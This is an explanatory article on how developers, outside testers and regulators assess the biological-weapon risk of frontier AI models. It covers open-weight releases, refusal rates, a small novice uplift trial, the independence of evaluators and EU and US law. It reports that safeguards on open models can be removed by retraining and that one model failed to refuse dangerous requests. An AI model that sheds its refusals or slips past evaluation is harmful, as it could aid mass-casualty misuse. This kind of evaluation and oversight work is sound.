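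Meta compared Code World Model, a coding model of modest size, with three open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model scored lowest on all three SecureBio question sets that Meta used. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Meta did not test what the model could do after malicious retraining. Meta assumed that a likely misuser would not be an expert in developing language models, and it plans to study retraining in future assessments. The low scores make this omission less serious than it would be for a stronger model, but they do not measure what retraining could achieve.

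Reflection AI faced a harder case when it assessed Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026, because Beam is far larger and more capable. The company rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" under its safety framework, which means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. It ran the same tests on Beam and 12 of those models. Of the 13, Beam ranked eighth on molecular biology, tied for third on virology and ranked first on human pathogens, where it led the next model by less than half a point.

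Beam also refused more than most of its rivals. It declined 64.6% of BioTIER's harmful requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Reflection AI measured gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate at 61.3%, about three points below Beam's. Marshall and colleagues had measured the same model at 47.1%, the highest rate of any open-weight model in their study, but they used different judges and settings, so their figure is not comparable with Beam's. These refusals do not constrain anyone who retrains the model, so they are weak grounds for releasing the weights.

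### The trial of Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education and had not studied beyond the undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Participants did not know which model they were using. Each had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat, with no help except from the model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted requirements and gave credit for how far each plan got through the necessary stages.

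People with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, and people with Beam scored 0.4. Nearly everyone scored zero, including eight people with Kimi K3 and nine with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Only three people scored above zero, too few to tell us much about which model is more helpful. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of the three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time by chance. Even if one Beam user in ten could also have produced a plan worth 56, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

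Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that written plans leave out laboratory skill, materials and troubleshooting. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The many zeros suggest that most beginners were still far from a workable plan after five hours with either model. They do not rule out substantial help for a minority, and the person who scored 56 is a reason to check for that. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

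### Does a small marginal risk justify a release?

Meta and Reflection AI both based their arguments on marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another hardly hinders an attacker but deprives researchers and businesses of a model they could have inspected, adapted and run privately. For a single release, this argument is strong if the comparison is sound.

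Comparing several releases shows the difficulty. The table gives scores on three of SecureBio's tests, taken from the two companies' assessments.

| Test | Code World Model | Best of Meta's three comparison models | Beam | Best of Reflection AI's 12 comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 48.1% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Virology (text only) | 23.8% | 40.7% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
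| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 59.3% |

Beam's marginal risk depends heavily on which models count as the baseline. Compared with the models Meta chose, Beam would have looked like a clear advance, scoring about 13 points higher on human pathogens and 11 higher on virology, but it was roughly level with or behind the models Reflection AI chose. The two assessments came out only six months apart, and part of the change in Beam's standing is due to the choice of comparison models. The gaps are approximate because the companies used different releases of some tests.

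Each open-weight release may add little risk even as the total grows. This "boiling frog" problem is especially hard to reverse because open weights stay available, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. With a hosted model, a company can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, which reduces the capabilities available to everyone.

An average comparison can also hide what a model adds, because a model that is ordinary overall may still be better than every other open model at one difficult task. Beam's first place on human pathogens is too narrow to be good evidence of this, but it is the kind of result to follow up in a marginal assessment.

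None of this shows that Reflection AI should have withheld Beam, since Kimi K3 would still have been available and withholding Beam could not have reduced the total risk. But that total needs its own assessment. For every open release, developers could report both what it adds to existing models and how much all available models together add to what people could do without them. Reflection AI's trial could have taken a step towards the second figure by including a group with only the internet. Without such a group, Beam could match Kimi K3 and be rated "Limited" even if both models were dangerous.

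Reflection AI's rating also considers barriers outside the model that make misuse difficult. This is a better argument than the comparison with other models, because strong barriers keep both total and marginal risk low. However, it needs evidence about the barriers themselves, and another model already being public does not strengthen them.

### Filtering the training data

Since people can strip most safeguards from an open-weight model, some researchers would prefer that it never learn the most dangerous material. Developers can use keyword searches and trained classifiers to find such material and remove it before training, so that every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum classifies this filtering as a limit on the model's capability, unlike trained refusals, which shape only how the model responds.

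Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the topics in BioTIER's catastrophic set, which they regard as a very small part of biology, and leaving dual-use research in the data so that approved scientists can ask the model about it. This would preserve most of a model's scientific value, but it depends on experts choosing the right topics to remove.

Reflection AI did not use this approach for Beam. Its filtering removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and the company plans to add filters for individual harms. The case for releasing Beam therefore rests on the other arguments, about marginal risk and barriers outside the model.

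How much filtering would help is uncertain, because much of the improvement in biology may come from general reasoning. The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in the filter, then compare their scores on hazardous knowledge and ordinary biology, which Mahato keeps separate. A useful filter would lower the hazardous knowledge score and leave the ordinary biology score almost unchanged. For models with open weights, evaluators would also need to check how much of the difference remained after retraining.

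### Barriers outside the model

A person with dangerous information still needs materials. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the US think tank IFP, identifies synthetic DNA as the point where controls have the most leverage. Companies that make DNA to order can verify customers and check each order against lists of dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer has used. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its guide, it noted that the law did not require such screening. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, according to Big Think. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats DNA oversight and model safeguards as critical points of control and argues that neither is enough alone.

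## Who checks the developers' judgements?

Developers choose most of the tests, set the cut-offs and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Research organisations, commercial testing firms and government institutes check parts of this work, usually at the developer's invitation. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to involve them: to confirm a developer's claims, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks, though supplying expertise does not by itself check the developer's conclusions.

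### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio has published the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which show how little time an outside tester gets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
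| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and the full report |

SecureBio needed only four days to find the main problem, which was that the model didn't refuse one class of dangerous request when the filters were off. Short access can therefore be enough to find a clear fault, but not to run a trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. An outside tester at this stage has to rely mainly on question sets, agent tasks and conversations, so its results are as hard to translate into real risk as the developer's own.

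SecureBio had even less time with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April. It reported that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could defeat the model's safeguards, so it was unsure how robust they were.

OpenAI received the final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model's release, but the public couldn't read it until 15 days after the release. Anyone deciding at launch whether to trust the model had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. SecureBio also could not have delayed the release if OpenAI had ignored its findings.

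### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio's full report reviews the assessment against AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI, published AEF-1 in December 2025. The nonprofit research organisation Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

SecureBio says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and text of its public reports. If its access to a model was inadequate, it discloses this in the report. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. Some companies pay SecureBio's costs. It discloses any payment and never accepts money that depends on the findings.

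SecureBio also has rules to keep developers from preparing models for its tests. Developers may not train on the questions, and they receive only summary scores, so they cannot tell which tasks a model failed. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the tasks it shares with developers. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, they might have leaked into its training data.

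The review against AEF-1 is a self-assessment, and SecureBio helped write the standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. On the checklist, evaluators report whether they "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.

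Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, and AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts. The gap in the checklist therefore matters most when evaluators would rather not disclose a conflict, but a detailed checklist is mainly meant to catch those evaluators.

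An earlier post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes financial and staffing ties between the forum's members, the AI industry and the charities that fund AI safety work. These ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified evaluators. Disclosure and a waiting period would be more practical.

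### Testing by invitation

Even with a checklist, evaluators still need developers to invite them back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Outside researchers depend on developers especially heavily in biology. The public version's filters block many of the questions an evaluator needs to ask, so a researcher without the developer's consent mostly measures the filters. As filters improve, outsiders depend more on that consent to find out what the underlying model can do, unless the model is open-weight.

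Companies also often choose and pay their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but they would still need access to the companies' models.

If developers can influence which findings come out, the published record will look too favourable. Suppose that 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and that evaluators publish all 80 favourable reports but only half of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see serious problems in 10 of 90 reports, or 11%, instead of the true 20%. SecureBio guards against this by publishing its own reports, although its policy lets it decide when publication is appropriate.

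In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed up four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. One safety researcher told NPR that their access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

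The programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of the four organisations specialises in biosecurity, so this first phase adds little to outside testing of models' biological capabilities.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks that embedded evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, direct contact with the board, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or public safety. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish. The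 two positions are compatible if that delay has a firm deadline.

### What evaluators have reason to keep secret

Some secrecy makes the public safer, because test questions and detailed results can help someone misuse a model. AISI describes a forum of evaluators who recognised the tension between explaining their methods openly and helping others reproduce dangerous abilities, but did not settle what to share.

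Third-party access also creates security risks, because each additional person or connection gives a thief another way to reach an unreleased model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compare the risks of different kinds of access and propose common tiers with security controls. The risk of theft is real, even though Google supported their work and developers have a stake in the subject.

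*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to private information so they can verify the company's claims. The public would then have to trust the auditors, which makes their independence more important.

Evaluators can publish much of what readers need to judge an assessment without revealing hazardous information. They can disclose who paid for it, how long they had access, which versions they tested and whether they agree with the developer's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for such reporting, which covers what each test measures, how evaluators ran it and how the results affected the developer's decision.

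### Government institutes

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do not depend on developers for income. Governments also have secret information about weapons that is unavailable to private testers, as the nuclear work with the NNSA shows. Both bodies used LAB-Bench in pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research.

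Governments still rely on a few private organisations for expertise in biology. CAISI gave SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose SecureBio for similar work in February 2026. SecureBio (2026) lists GovAI and Nemesys Insights among its partners in the European project. Nemesys Insights also worked with Amazon on the threshold exceedance framework.

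Few experts can judge these risks, so some overlap between developers' checks and outside ones is hard to avoid, and both may miss the same things. OpenAI uses SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in its own ratings, and SecureBio runs the test again as an outside assessor. If the test misses an important obstacle to making a weapon, running it again will not reveal the mistake. A regulator would learn more from tests that another team built on different assumptions.

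Government review can also be too secretive. A US executive order allows "up to thirty days" for reviewing a new model before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the case of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. It recommends a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to restrict it and gave its reasons. If a government can delay a release without explanation, outsiders cannot check its judgement either, even if it is independent of the developer.

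### What the law requires

Laws can require a developer to evaluate a model, to reveal how it did so, or both.

| Rule | Status | Duties on evaluation | Duties on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, then assess and reduce serious risks | Keep documentation and report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Assess CBRN risk, with outside evaluators under specified conditions | Report to the AI Office on each model |
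| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow a framework that the developer writes | Publish the framework and summaries of risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely left to the developer's framework | Publish the framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly outside audit of compliance, from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |
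| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No legal duty |

The EU imposes the most direct duty to evaluate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce any "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice lists CBRN among the risks that every signatory must assess. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the Code requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions. Signatories can go without them if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and find nobody qualified. The second exception makes it somewhat important who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office has held a workshop on that question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators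 of General-Purpose AI models*.

Most of the resulting reports go to the AI Office rather than the public. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would let the Commission inspect a model's weights and the systems that run it, at every level of access the developer gives its own staff. On paper, this is much more access than most private evaluators receive, and the Commission would not need the developer to invite it.

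California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing such risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model, including how far outsiders took part. But the law does not prescribe a biology test or define an unacceptable result, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

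New York's law takes the same approach to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but requires them to report incidents faster. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, so the incentives differ greatly even where the duties overlap.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without testing the model on biology. How much the audit reveals about CBRN risk will therefore depend on how specific the company's framework is.

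The White House accord is broader but has no legal force. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

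### GovAI's findings on the EU

The EU's rules still leave developers a lot of discretion over biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies three problems this causes.

Regulators cannot easily compare evaluations, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has three published scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 55.8% to 63.1%, partly because OpenAI and SecureBio treat refusals differently. All three may be correct, but a regulator who compared one company's highest score with another's lowest could rank the models wrongly. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on the same problem (NTI, 2026). NTI treats a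 result as describing a model together with its settings, tools and safeguards, under a particular test procedure.

GovAI also finds that evaluations concentrate on the standard public version and are less consistent in covering trusted access, where faults like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra would matter most. Its recommendations include evaluating trusted access separately and reporting how well safeguards withstand misuse.

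Regulators also have a limited view of how developers monitor and respond to biological risks before and after release. A pre-release assessment cannot show later changes in safeguards, such as the drop in GPT-5.5's refusals that Marshall and colleagues measured. GovAI recommends continued monitoring after release, with set procedures for escalating concerns and reporting incidents.

GovAI's other main recommendation is that developers link each capability threshold to a named response. The AI Office could then check whether a company had done what it said it would, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Some of GovAI's proposals would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Companies that have not signed the Code can propose other ways to comply with the Act.
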